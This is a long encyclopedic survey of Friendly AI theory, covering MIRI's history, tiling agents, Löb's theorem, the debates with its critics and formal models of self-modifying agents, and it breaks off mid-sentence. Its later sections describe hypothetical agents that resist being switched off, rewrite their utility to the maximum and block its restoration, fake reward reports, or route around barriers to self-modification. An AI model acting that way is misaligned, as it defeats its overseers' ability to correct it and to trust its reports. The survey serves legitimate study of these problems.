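# Friendly AI theory: its aims, its mathematics of self-modifying agents, and the people who developed it

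## What Friendly AI research set out to do

Friendly AI theory is a research programme on how to build a machine that benefits humanity and keeps doing so as it rewrites its own program. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher, began it around 2001 at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For about a decade the work was mostly long essays on how an artificial mind might represent and revise its goals. From 2012 it became largely mathematical, drawing on logic and decision theory, and this mathematical part was later called "agent foundations".

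The capital F marks a technical term. The institute's introductory article, *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defined it as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. A month later, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), a design study of nearly book length, defined Friendly AI as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns outward behaviour, and Yudkowsky did not mean that engineers should copy the human instinct for friendship. It also covers every system above that threshold, however advanced, so he ruled out safeguards that work only while the machine has limited intelligence or believes something false, because they fail once the machine improves. By 2010 the definition also required durability. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks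 from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) described the institute's aim as AI with benevolent motivations "that are reliably stable under self-improvement".

### Which goals, and how to keep them

That wording combines the question of what goals a powerful machine should have with the question of how it can keep those goals while its code changes. The founding texts divide the work in several ways, but all of them separate these two questions.

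In 2001 Yudkowsky distinguished three problems: getting a particular decision right (which he called Friendship content), building an AI that can learn what is right (acquisition), and building one that wants to learn it (structure). He thought only structure was unique to Friendly AI. He said drawing up lists of prohibitions was "worse than useless" without acquisition and structure, because programmers would certainly make mistakes and the AI had to be able to recover from them.

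Three years later, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) restated the task in terms of an invariant, a property that stays the same through every change. He described three problems. The first was how a self-modifying goal system could maintain an invariant, and the second was choosing something nice for the machine to do. The third, which he considered the hard part, was finding a way to specify invariants that would not accidentally wipe out the human species. Even an AI that kept its goal perfectly might fill the solar system with ever larger representations of total reward, if its invariant referred to a reward button pressed whenever users are pleased, or with tiny smiley faces, if it had been trained to make humans smile.

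In *Technical definitions of FAI*, a message to a mailing list in January 2005, Yudkowsky (2005) proposed a more precise definition of Friendliness as an invariant that a recursively self-improving optimiser can be proved to obey. He recognised that such a proof would settle little. His example was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal reward-maximising agent. If someone built a self-improving version and proved that it would always maximise its "reward channel", the machine could change what that phrase referred to, from the green button on its casing to an internal counter, and the theorem would still hold. He therefore also wanted a checkable procedure for translating a human intention into an invariant, and he listed "intend something good" as a separate problem.

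In 2004 he called the maintenance of an invariant "relatively straightforward from a theoretical standpoint", but he later changed his view, and the problem became the centre of the mathematical programme. In 2013 he announced a draft paper on it in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, based on research he had done with Marcello Herreshoff. The most direct formalisation had run into an obstacle related to Gödel's theorems. The draft offered partial ways round it for agents that reason by logic, but no satisfactory one for agents that reason with probabilities.

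Tractability partly explains that concentration. MIRI's research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), named three challenges: making an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals formally, and ensuring that the agent helps its programmers to correct it. It defined an "aligned" system as a smarter-than-human system that reliably pursues beneficial goals. Soares and Fallenstein reported that the first challenge raised the most questions that researchers could work on at the time.

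Correction is on their list because the two original questions interfere with each other. *What is Friendly AI?* describes a machine in a car factory whose ultimate goal is to paint cars green. The factory then decides it wants red cars. A machine that understands its own goal system will predict that a new goal would lead it to paint cars red, which it will count as a loss by its current goal. The better a machine is at keeping its goals, the more it matters that the goals were right to begin with, or that the machine regards them as open to revision.

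### Why self-modification stood at the centre

Engineers normally repair a faulty product after seeing it fail. The founders of the programme thought this might be impossible with a machine that improves itself. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, by Muehlhauser and Helm, describes the resulting proposal to give the machine the right goals before it self-improves beyond human control. Yudkowsky, in *Creating Friendly AI*, asked designers to assume that the machine would change its own architecture rapidly and without human input, and that the first version would have to reach superhuman intelligence with no unrecoverable errors.

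Yudkowsky called these assumptions conservative in an engineer's sense. The designer of a toll bridge should plan for ten times the expected traffic, most of it heavy trucks, even though its financier should plan for half. He also believed that a very fast takeoff was the most likely outcome. The engineering argument holds without that belief, provided a fast takeoff is likely enough to justify designing for it.

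An error in the goals also tends to perpetuate itself. Each version of the AI designs the next and judges the design by its own goals. If those goals are wrong, it will count a successor that shares them as a success, and each version will pursue the same mistake with greater ability. Random faults in self-modification are a further danger. Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues imagined an AI that must make a million sequential changes to its code without a catastrophic error. Even if each change has only a one-in-a-million chance of ruining the goal system, independently of the others, the chance that the goals survive all of them is (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent.

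This is why the programme turned to mathematical proof. In the 2013 post, Yudkowsky required that no modification add a significant new and independent risk, though he disclaimed any hope of absolute safety. Testing on sample problems adds such a risk every time. Proofs do not if their axioms are true, because then even a million proofs are all correct together. The remaining risk is mainly that the axioms are false. He thought proof suited at least the early stages of self-improvement, because code runs on computer chips, which are almost perfectly deterministic. To allow for hardware errors, he had called in the 2005 message for designs that a single flipped bit could not destroy.

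An obvious difficulty for Friendly AI is that no general method can tell what an arbitrary program will do, or even whether it multiplies numbers correctly. In a chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, Yudkowsky replied that engineers don't have to work with arbitrary programs. They make chips that multiply reliably by choosing designs they understand, just as a civil engineer who promises that a bridge will carry 30 tons needs to find only one design that provably can. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but it places a heavy demand on AI researchers, who must understand the systems they build. It doesn't help with a system assembled from working parts by people who don't understand the whole, an approach the same chapter describes as a path to catastrophe.

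### A change of program as the building of a successor

Self-modification is awkward to reason about directly because the agent that decides on the change is also the agent that changes. Friendly AI researchers avoid this problem by treating self-modification as a case of one agent building another.

An agent that wants a road can lay it itself or build a second agent to do the work. If it builds a second agent, it has good reason to make that agent want the road too, since such an agent is the most likely to produce one. It needs no separate desire to reproduce or to preserve its values. If the second agent runs on the first one's hardware and shares most of its code, and the first agent hands over control and stops, an observer would say that the agent had modified itself. The first agent faces the same decision in both cases, because it has to judge whether the second agent's existence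 would serve its goal.

Most modifications are small, so the theory concentrates on agents that build successors very like themselves. If each agent approves of a successor with the same goal and the same way of deciding, the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. A property that agents are willing to pass on without end is therefore called "tiling". *Understanding Trust*, a more recent study by Demski, explains that this matters for safety because good properties at the start are not enough if the system later has a motive to remove its safeguards. Demski includes removal by manipulating people, so the concern applies even if a machine never edits its own source code.

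An agent could easily decide whether to approve its successor if it could check everything the successor might do. Yudkowsky discussed this in a talk at Stanford University, abridged as MIRI's *AI Alignment*. A program for noughts and crosses could simulate its successor's reply to every possible move and switch over only if all the replies were perfect. But a successor simple enough to simulate in full cannot be a real improvement on its maker. Anyone who could predict each move of a strong chess program would already play as well as the program, though one can still predict that it will beat a human opponent. A self-improving agent needs similarly abstract grounds for trusting a successor, because it cannot foresee the successor's particular actions. The research programme named this requirement the Vingean principle, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

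The model drew criticism as soon as the draft appeared. One commenter on the 2013 post pointed out that the Chinese economy is also a self-improving system, as is a chess program that tunes its own evaluation of positions. The commenter argued that there were perhaps ten billion candidate models, so work on any one of them was unlikely to matter. Yudkowsky answered that a definite model, even a wrong one, lets people state exactly what it fails to do. That is a good defence of the model as a starting point, but it leaves open how closely real machines would resemble it. The post described the paper's content as "very far off from how a realistic AI would work".

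Yudkowsky justified the idealisation with the history of chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move necessarily follows from the one before. In 1950 Claude Shannon described how to play perfectly with unlimited computing power, by searching the tree of all possible continuations. It took another 47 years for a practical machine to beat the world champion, but by then its builders knew what they were approximating. Yudkowsky held that Friendly AI was still at Poe's stage, because nobody could have written the program even with unlimited computing power.

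This approach produced separate problems and proposals, each with its own assumptions, rather than a single theory. A general survey would hide where they fail, so after the history, the sections below work through them one at a time, from definitions to known flaws. Most of these sections rely on a small vocabulary from decision theory and logic.

### Utility and expected utility

A utility function U assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that the agent prefers. An agent seldom knows which outcome an action will bring, so it weighs the utilities by their probabilities. The expected utility of an action a is

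EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o),

where the sum runs over all outcomes o, and P(o | a) is the probability of o if the agent does a. An expected-utility maximiser picks the action with the highest total. A robot that has to fill a cauldron might have U = 1 if the cauldron is full and U = 0 if it is empty, in which case the expected utility of an action is simply the probability that it leaves the cauldron full.

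The usual argument for describing advanced agents in this way is that agents whose choices fit no utility function can lose money and get nothing in return. Yudkowsky's Stanford talk gives an example of such choices. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 per cent chance of $5 million, and most also prefer a 45 per cent chance of $5 million to a 50 per cent chance of $1 million. If getting nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires U($1m) > 0.9 · U($5m). The second requires 0.45 · U($5m) > 0.5 · U($1m), which is equivalent to 0.9 · U($5m) > U($1m) and so contradicts the first.

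The gamble with the lower odds is the other gamble preceded by a coin toss. Someone with these preferences will therefore pay a penny before the toss to switch to the $5 million gamble and, if the coin comes up heads, another penny to switch back. The argument shows that such preferences can be exploited if somebody offers the trades. It does not show that every capable machine will contain an explicit utility function, and the talk claims only that a sufficiently advanced agent will behave as if it had one.

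### Proofs, and theories that describe their own proofs

A formal theory consists of a precise language, a set of axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of formulas in which each is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a computer can check it. The notation T ⊢ φ means theory T proves formula φ. Peano arithmetic, the standard example, has axioms for zero, the step from each number to the next, addition, multiplication and induction.

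Formulas and proofs are strings of symbols, so they can be encoded as numbers. Kurt Gödel used this in 1931 to let arithmetic describe its own proofs. The formula □φ, called the provability predicate, means "some number encodes a proof of φ in T". Unlike T ⊢ φ, which is a statement about T from outside, □φ is a sentence of arithmetic that can be reasoned about within T. Whenever T proves φ, it also proves □φ, because the proof of φ can be checked within T.

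Trust in a theory runs the other way, from the existence of a proof to the truth of what it proves. The soundness schema expresses that trust by one statement for each formula φ:

□φ → φ.

Mathematicians who work in Peano arithmetic take all these statements for granted. The theory itself cannot prove them all, and two theorems mark the limit. Both apply to any theory T that is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. Write ⊥ for a contradiction such as 0 = 1. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent theory cannot prove its own consistency:

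if T is consistent, then T ⊬ ¬□⊥.

In his 2005 message, Yudkowsky allowed for this by suggesting that the machine might prove only that it is stable if Peano arithmetic is consistent. But consistency is weaker than soundness. Adding the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent" to Peano arithmetic produces a theory that is still consistent, by Gödel's theorem, but proves something untrue.

Martin Löb's theorem of 1955 covers the soundness schema one formula at a time:

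if T ⊢ □φ → φ, then T ⊢ φ.

A theory T can prove "if φ is provable in T, then φ is true" only when it can already prove φ. Gödel's result follows from substituting ⊥ for φ. The statement □⊥ → ⊥ means that T is consistent, so if T proved it, T would also prove ⊥.

Löb's theorem limits how an agent that acts only on proofs can choose a successor. Suppose the successor will take any action it can prove safe, using the same theory as its maker. To approve the successor in advance, the maker would like to prove that if the successor proves an action safe, the action is safe. This is an instance of the soundness schema, and by Löb's theorem the maker can prove it only for actions it could have proved safe on its own.

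## How the programme began and became mathematical, 2000 to 2013

### An institute to hasten AI

The institute behind this work began with the aim of quickly building a smarter-than-human machine. In *The Plan to Singularity* (January 2000), Yudkowsky proposed a non-profit "Singularity Institute", named after the moment when technology first produces greater-than-human intelligence. It would fund a "seed AI", a self-improving program that starts below human level. He was in a hurry because he thought nanotechnology was the most likely cause of human extinction, and he wanted a superhuman mind in place before anyone could use nanotechnology in a war. He set 2010 as the target date and hoped for 2005. He also advised supporters to prepare to oppose or evade AI regulation.

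Yudkowsky founded the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins on 27 July 2000. Accounts of its first aim differ. MIRI now gives the original goal as "accelerating progress towards smarter-than-human AI". The institute's tax returns for 2000 to 2006, quoted in Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology by outsiders, give the mission as creating a "Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". Organisations file these returns after the year they cover, so the wording may be later than the founding, and the plan of January 2000 supports MIRI's version. The institute was certainly studying Friendly AI by spring 2001, as an announcement carried in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status* shows, but its long-term purpose was still to build the first superhuman AI.

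### *Creating Friendly AI* and its author's second thoughts

In *Creating Friendly AI*, published that June, Yudkowsky tried to design a mind that could survive its makers' mistakes. His ideal was a Friendly AI that would do the right thing even if all its programmers were wrong about what that was. If a later researcher wrote a better book on a different philosophical basis, the machine would redesign itself to match. Real machines would fall short of this, but he wanted them at least to be sensitive to what their programmers had intended, including any intention that the machine should outgrow them. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who later became one of the programme's main critics, endorsed it as the most intelligent writing about AI he had read in many years.

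Yudkowsky soon abandoned part of the reasoning behind the book. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008) he recalled that in 2001 he had thought of Friendliness as a precaution, because a design known to be friendly was better than one that might not be. He was not sure then that a superintelligence could devote itself to something as pointless as making paperclips. He changed his mind some time after 2002, while writing a science-fiction story about a device that forces particular outcomes. The story led him to the general idea of an optimisation process, which is anything that steers the future into a narrow range of possibilities. Human intelligence and natural selection are both examples. An optimiser built around a model of the world and a utility function will steer towards whatever the function rewards, so its intelligence does not improve its goals. He concluded that a goal system he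 had designed in 1997 would have wiped out humanity and turned everything within reach into general-purpose tools, such as computers with no programs to run.

He gave up the book itself more gradually. In 2003 he called it "confessedly incomplete", and in 2006 he asked people to link instead to his new chapter on AI risk, which later appeared in *Global Catastrophic Risks*.

### Hibbard's objections

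The 2003 admission was a reply to Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, Hibbard (2003) argued that the institute had overlooked politics. Individual researchers might have the key ideas, but the most powerful AIs would run on "$5,000,000,000 computers owned by wealthy organizations". Companies would build their AIs to seek profit, and governments would build theirs to seek military and political power, unless a public movement and a regulator made them do otherwise. He added that the institute's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them, so a company could define them to suit itself. *Creating Friendly AI* did define Friendliness, but by a procedure in which the machine separates what human minds share from individual personality and derives altruism from the shared part.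 Hibbard pointed out that only a superintelligence could carry out this procedure, so until then the programmers would choose the machine's values.

Yudkowsky (2003) answered the next day that there was nothing to fight over. He argued that anyone who knew how to give an AI a chosen set of values could as easily give it values representative of the whole species, and that anyone who didn't would destroy everyone, themselves included, whatever they had meant to ask for. This argument depends on his expectation that one machine would improve itself very rapidly and leave the rest behind. He conceded that ordinary politics might apply to powerful programs that could not do that, but said they were not the kind of AI he worried about. Hibbard was right about who would own the largest machines. Yudkowsky's reply also doesn't really answer Hibbard's point about the period before superintelligence,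 because companies can use a limited AI for narrow ends without knowing how to build a Friendly one.

Yudkowsky conceded the point about definitions. He said that a finished theory would have to refer only to things that physically exist, information that reaches the AI's senses, and computations the AI knows how to perform, a standard that the later mathematics tried to meet. Hibbard (2005) found in *Critique of the SIAI Collective Volition Theory* that the institute's next proposal had removed the undefined terms but still neglected politics.

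The two men also quarrelled over Hibbard's 2001 proposal that a machine should learn to recognise expressions of human happiness and value them. Yudkowsky answered it in his chapter with his example of the tiny smiley faces. Hibbard (2006) protested that the chapter went on to discuss a failed army experiment with neural networks, a method he had never proposed. Yudkowsky (2006) explained that other researchers had made similar mistakes, but Hibbard had published his. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (2012), Hibbard still rejected the smiley-face example but admitted another error, that the machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. This concedes most of Yudkowsky's argument, because in both cases the machine raises its score in the easiest way available, which is not what its designer intended.

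### From essays to a list of problems

For several years the institute put much of its effort into other things. According to Timelines, Yudkowsky had told a mailing list in 2003 that he needed "extremely bright programmers" and hoped to attract them with a book on rationality. The book became a long series of blog posts, and in February 2009 he used them to start LessWrong, a community blog. From 2006 the institute also ran the Singularity Summit, an annual conference on future technology.

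LessWrong attracted people who liked to state problems exactly, and people outside the institute's staff did much of the next technical work there and in related email discussions. Wei Dai, known for his work in cryptography, proposed updateless decision theory in 2009. Vladimir Nesov posed a puzzle about whether to pay up on a bet one has already lost. Vladimir Slepnev described agents that choose by searching for proofs about the consequences of their own actions. Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, had noticed a way such agents can go wrong, which the group called the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take either $5 or $10. It supposes that it takes the $5, recalls that it always takes whatever is worth more, concludes that the $10 must be worth less, and takes the $5. The argument is absurd, but it is hard to say which step is wrong. Once the agent has taken the $5, the statement "if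 I take the $10, I get nothing" is true in ordinary logic, because its "if" clause is false.

Goertzel attacked the whole direction in October 2010. He had held the title of director of research at the institute while it helped to fund his project OpenCog, an open-source attempt to build general AI. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), he complained that he could find no careful argument for the belief that advanced AI without a proof of safety would very probably end humanity, so he assembled one from what he had heard. It made four claims: a mind picked at random would be unlikely to care about humans; human values are fragile, so a rough copy of them would go wrong; a sudden takeoff is fairly likely; and a takeoff that does not start from a provably Friendly design will probably end badly. Goertzel found the first claim plausible and doubted the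 rest. He wrote that human values have changed throughout history and seemed robust, and he expected AI to approach gradually the level at which a takeoff could begin.

He also doubted that anyone could produce the proof. It would concern an ideal computer, whereas real computers obey laws of physics that scientists keep revising. It would also need a precise definition of "friendliness" as a goal, which nobody could supply. And he suspected that any system clever enough to matter would be partly unpredictable on realistic hardware. He proposed building early systems, such as artificial toddlers and robot butlers, and studying their ethics by experiment. Yudkowsky later answered the objection about physics by saying that the theorems would be about the machine's reasoning and would leave the outside world uncertain. That is a good answer to that objection, but it doesn't address the vagueness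 of the goal, which Yudkowsky himself regarded as a hard problem.

Luke Muehlhauser, who arrived as an intern in April 2011 and was executive director by November, published a list of open problems at the end of that year. He sorted them under safe architectures, safe goals and strategy. The architecture problems included several the programme later worked on: how an agent can change how it makes decisions without ending up worse off, how to handle logical uncertainty, and how to keep a utility function meaningful when the agent replaces its model of the world. On the first, he cited Yudkowsky's argument that existing decision theories fail because of Löb's theorem. Muehlhauser warned that he had probably stated all the problems badly, and that stating them well was part of the work. He also left open whether to aim at Friendly AI or at a confined machine that only answers questions, and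 whether research should come before raising money and support.

### Karnofsky's "tool" AI

Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, explained in May 2012 why he would not recommend the institute to donors. Karnofsky (2012) asked readers to imagine that it had built an AI with a formal argument for its Friendliness, and that a hundred of the world's most able and experienced people had checked the argument. He still put the chance of catastrophe above 90 per cent. The proof might contain an error, the formal goal might fail to capture what its designers intended, or the machine's model of the world might be flawed, and no experiment would have tested any of it. He quoted Wei Dai, who had pointed out that even after decades of practice, cryptographers still publish security proofs that turn out to be wrong or to rest on a wrong definition of security.

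His other objection was that the institute had ignored an easier option, which was to build a "tool" instead of an "agent". An agent works out which action would maximise some quantity and then performs it, while a tool only reports the result. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky argued that programmers could leave out the step of acting in almost any software, and that a very capable tool would have no motive to deceive anyone. He added that such a tool could even help to solve the problem of Friendliness, which would make earlier work on the subject unnecessary.

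Muehlhauser had read a draft and agreed that most of the complaints were either correct or ones the institute had never answered clearly in writing. Yudkowsky's *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) took up only the second objection. He argued that a program that explains plans to people must contain a model of those people and some criterion for a good explanation, so "just make suggestions" is harder to program than to say in English. In an example he borrowed from a reader, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine reports that he will certainly die of it soon. The patient kills himself, which gets rid of the disease at no cost. Yudkowsky also argued that people could not check the advice of a machine much cleverer than they are. He pointed out that a chess program's full reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions. Against the claim that software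 naturally takes the form of a tool, he noted that cars adjust their fuel mixture and trading programs place orders without asking anyone.

The case of the patient is weaker than it looks, because it assumes a machine that chooses its reports for their effect on the reader, and Karnofsky's tool ranks actions before it reports on them. The point about checking is stronger. Yudkowsky also conceded that if people could build a superhuman planner that did not modify itself, which he thought unlikely, they would not need to solve the problems of self-modification. He would then have less use for specialists in the mathematics of self-reference, the field the institute was about to choose.

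### The workshops and the decision of 2013

The first Workshop on Logic, Probability, and Reflection ran from 11 to 18 November 2012. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff brought their work on self-modifying agents and refined it with Paul Christiano and Mihály Bárász. The workshop also produced a way for a theory to assign probabilities to its own statements, which Christiano continued to develop. A second workshop ran from 3 to 24 April 2013. The paper on tiling agents again credits Christiano and Bárász for their help there, along with Benya Fallenstein, Patrick LaVictoire, Daniel Dewey, Qiaochu Yuan, Stuart Armstrong, Jacob Steinhardt, Jessica Taylor and Andrew Critch.

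The institute changed its name and its plans between the two workshops. Singularity University took over the Summit, and the separate Center for Applied Rationality took over the teaching of rationality. After dozens of hours of planning and advice from more than twenty outsiders, MIRI (2013) announced in April that it would do less public outreach and turn its research to the mathematics of Friendly AI. This work appealed to the institute partly because mathematicians paid attention to it. Muehlhauser, in *Greetings from The Executive Director* (2013), reported that Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, had commented on a draft of the first result within hours of its publication.

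The fullest account of the reasons comes from a meeting on 27 October 2013 with Karnofsky, Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. MIRI (2014) described the three as members of the effective altruism community, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Yudkowsky said the institute should work on the problem because civilisation was not dealing with it. He had never had much hope of handing a set of results to a careless AI project thirty years later. He thought the builders would have to design for safety from the beginning, and he wanted to gather people who could do that research.

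Muehlhauser's further reasons were that other groups now did the outreach and strategic studies, and that technical problems attracted more capable people, who might then think about strategy too. He also expected some strategic questions to become clear only to people who were trying to build the systems. He said that the easiest route to general AI was probably "some massive kluge of machine learning and narrow AI algorithms", with an architecture very different from one designed for safety. The institute chose its mathematics knowing that the first powerful machines might not resemble the agents it studied.

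Steinhardt, who worked on machine learning, doubted that safety had to come from proofs or that mathematicians were the best people to work on it. Yudkowsky said he trusted a statistical guarantee only under the conditions it covered. After a thousand successful draws from a barrel, he would trust the next one if it came from the same barrel. But a machine that became superintelligent would no longer be in the conditions under which anyone had tested it. His smiley-face machine might pass ten thousand trials because at first it could get smiles only by making people happy. Amodei and Steinhardt replied that a machine with such a crude grasp of happiness would fail long before it became dangerous. Yudkowsky answered that the machine would fully understand the difference between smiles and happiness, and that its programmers would be the ones who had misunderstood its goal. The rest of the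 system can detect a false belief through the failed predictions it causes, but nothing in the world corrects a wrong goal in the same way.

Steinhardt accepted that specifying goals was a real problem, but he expected commercial developers to work on it because they would want machines to do things that are hard to specify by hand. He mentioned programs that infer a driver's goals by watching the driver. Yudkowsky asked who was working on the general problem. Steinhardt could name nobody, and Yudkowsky predicted that the same would be true in thirty years. Less than four years later, Christiano, Amodei and colleagues published a method for training machines on human judgements of their behaviour.

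## Whether an agent that maximises utility would keep its own goals

A common objection to Friendly AI is that a machine able to rewrite its own code could delete whatever its makers put there. Yudkowsky answered that being able to change a goal does not give the machine a reason to change it. Like the machine that paints cars green, it would judge a new goal by its present one. Yudkowsky and colleagues compared it to Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people. They expected most utility functions to be stable in the same way, "provided that the AI can correctly project" the results of its modifications. If they are right, a Friendly AI needs no separate conscience to restrain it, but its designers have to find, among the minds they could build, one that prefers to be Friendly.

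The argument is a comparison of expected utilities. Suppose an agent's utility is the number of paperclips that ever exist because of it, and it expects to make 1,000 a year for ten years. Someone offers it 500 paperclips to adopt a different goal, making staples. With the new goal it would make 10,000 staples and no more paperclips. The agent compares

EU(keep) = 10 × 1,000 = 10,000

EU(switch) = 500 + 0 = 500

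and refuses. The staples do not appear in the second line because the agent's utility function still counts only paperclips when it chooses.

With other numbers, the agent would agree to change its goal. Suppose a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips alarms its owners so much that they are 90 per cent likely to switch it off at once. Keeping that goal would then yield an expected 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 paperclips. Suppose also that a goal valuing paperclips and staples equally would reassure the owners completely, and that the agent would then make 5,000 of each. Changing its goal would yield more paperclips, so the agent would change it. The argument therefore supports a strong tendency to keep goals, with exceptions that depend on the circumstances.

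### Omohundro's drives

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made this reasoning part of a general claim about advanced AI. *The basic AI drives* (Omohundro, 2008) predicts that almost all sufficiently advanced systems will protect their utility functions from modification. It also predicts that they will try to improve themselves, make their goals explicit, protect themselves from harm, and acquire resources. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present in a system of any design unless someone explicitly counteracts them. In a conference talk later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he applied them to a chess-playing robot. He argued that the robot will try to stop people from switching it off, because it cannot play chess when it is off.

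Omohundro thought it hopeless to stop such a machine from modifying itself, because it would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If its makers gave it an aversion to editing its source code, it might build a second machine to run the improved program, or write a new layer of software on top of the old one and edit that. He concluded that designers should accept self-improvement and focus on what goals it would serve.

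Omohundro allowed three exceptions to the protection of goals. A utility function might refer to itself, for instance by rewarding the time during which the function stored in the machine has the value zero. A very large utility function might use so much memory that the machine would gain by deleting parts it never expected to need. In the third exception, which he credited to Carl Shulman, an agent in a conflict might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm the agent itself, and show this to its opponents to make them less likely to attack. Omohundro regarded all three as odd cases. The third may be less odd than he suggested, since it works wherever others can see an agent's goals and respond to them, as the paperclip maker's owners do.

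### Three kinds of self-modifying agent

The informal argument assumes that the agent foresees what a modification will do and judges the result by its present goal. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalises the argument to examine what happens without those assumptions. The paper grew out of one of the local workshops that MIRI supported, and Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, was a co-author.

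In their model, an agent takes an action at each step and receives a percept, its sensor input. Its belief gives the probability of each percept after each possible history of actions and percepts. Its policy is the rule for choosing its next action from the history. A utility function u gives each step a score between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies a score k steps ahead by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Total utility is the sum of these discounted scores, so it cannot exceed 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

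To allow self-modification, Everitt and colleagues gave each action a second component, which selects the policy or the utility function for the next step. Every agent in the model chooses the action with the highest expected value of

u(h₁) + γ · u(h₂) + γ² · u(h₃) + …,

where h₁ is the history after the next step, h₂ the history after the one following, and so on. The agents differ in which utility function they put into this sum and in which policy they assume will choose their later actions.

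| Agent | Utility function that judges the future | Does it foresee how a modification changes its later actions? | Attitude to changing its goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have at the time | No, but the result is the same if it does | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The one it has now | No | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The one it has now | Yes | Avoids it if it would lead to worse actions |

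In their example, a hedonistic agent plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It finds a bug that lets it set its own utility function to 1 in all circumstances. Every step then scores 1, and the total is 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible value, so the modification is optimal by the agent's own standard. The agent now has no reason to play well, and in the worst case it will only try to survive and stop anyone from restoring the old function.

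The ignorant agent assumes that its present policy will go on choosing its actions even if it modifies itself. Everitt and colleagues proved that two plans that differ only in a self-modification have the same value for such an agent. It has no incentive to damage itself, but it may do so by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and wrecks its computer. Designers are likely to build an ignorant agent if they think of it as separate from its environment.

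For the realistic agent, they proved that if the first policy is optimal, every policy the agent later adopts will also act optimally, as judged by the original utility function u₁. The proof goes step by step, assuming at each step that the agent has acted optimally so far. Suppose the agent considers a successor that would do worse than its present policy after some percept. The model gives every percept a positive probability, so the possible loss makes the expected value of choosing that successor lower than that of keeping the present policy. Since the agent always takes the best available action, it will not choose the successor.

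Everitt and colleagues admitted that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", because these agents are defined to maximise u₁ with correct foresight. The theorem adds that no optimal choice makes the agent's actions worse as judged by u₁, even if it breaks ties arbitrarily. Hibbard had proved in 2012 only that at least one optimal agent does not modify itself. The realistic agent may still change its code without making its actions worse, for example to run faster, so designers need not penalise self-modification as such.

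The theorem covers changes to the utility function but not to the information it receives. If the realistic chess player's utility is the reward it is sent, it will refuse to set its utility to 1, but it may still tamper with the chess program so that the program reports wins that never happened. Omohundro discussed a similar robot that adds to its internal count of games won instead of playing. His remedy was to define utility by what the designer wants to happen in the world. This is hard in the model of Everitt and colleagues because utility depends only on the agent's actions and percepts, so a designer would have to use those to distinguish a real win from a faked one.

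### Whether rationality requires an agent to keep its goal

The realistic agent is defined to judge the future by its present goal. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, the philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) question whether rationality requires this too. They argue that an agent which drops a goal does not thereby fail to take a necessary means to any goal it has. A LessWrong discussion of the paper gives a simplified version of one of their examples, in which Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button, and she does not press it. She paints on the first day and stops on the second, when she no longer wants a blue wall. The philosophers conclude that she is never irrational about means and ends.

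A critic in the discussion replied that she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still wants the wall to be blue and pressing the button is necessary to make it so. Southan answered that an agent can foresee that it will no longer have the goal, and can therefore treat the failure to achieve it as irrelevant.

The disagreement is largely about what it means to have a goal. For an agent that maximises the expected number of blue walls, the critic is right, because not pressing the button leads to fewer blue walls. Southan, Ward and Semler have shown at most that an agent could have a goal in a looser sense and give it up without a mistake in reasoning. This matters for Omohundro's claim because it is meant to cover systems of any design. Southan accepted in the discussion that AI systems might preserve their goals for other reasons, such as a resemblance to humans.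 Whether a particular machine will preserve its goals therefore depends on how it makes decisions, not just on whether it is rational.

### Agents that make mistakes

Everitt and colleagues also assumed that the agent always finds the best action and knows which of its actions will modify it, and how. *Preference stability*, a reference article on LessWrong, points out that a less capable agent might be willing to keep its goal but unable to tell which changes to its code would preserve it. Even an agent that understands its code well will run into Löb's theorem if it approves successors only by proof.

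Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the same model and relaxed these assumptions one at a time. They began with an agent that optimises imperfectly. At the start, its expected utility is at most a small amount ε below the best possible. They proved that after t steps its expected loss, compared with putting the original policy back in charge, can be as large as

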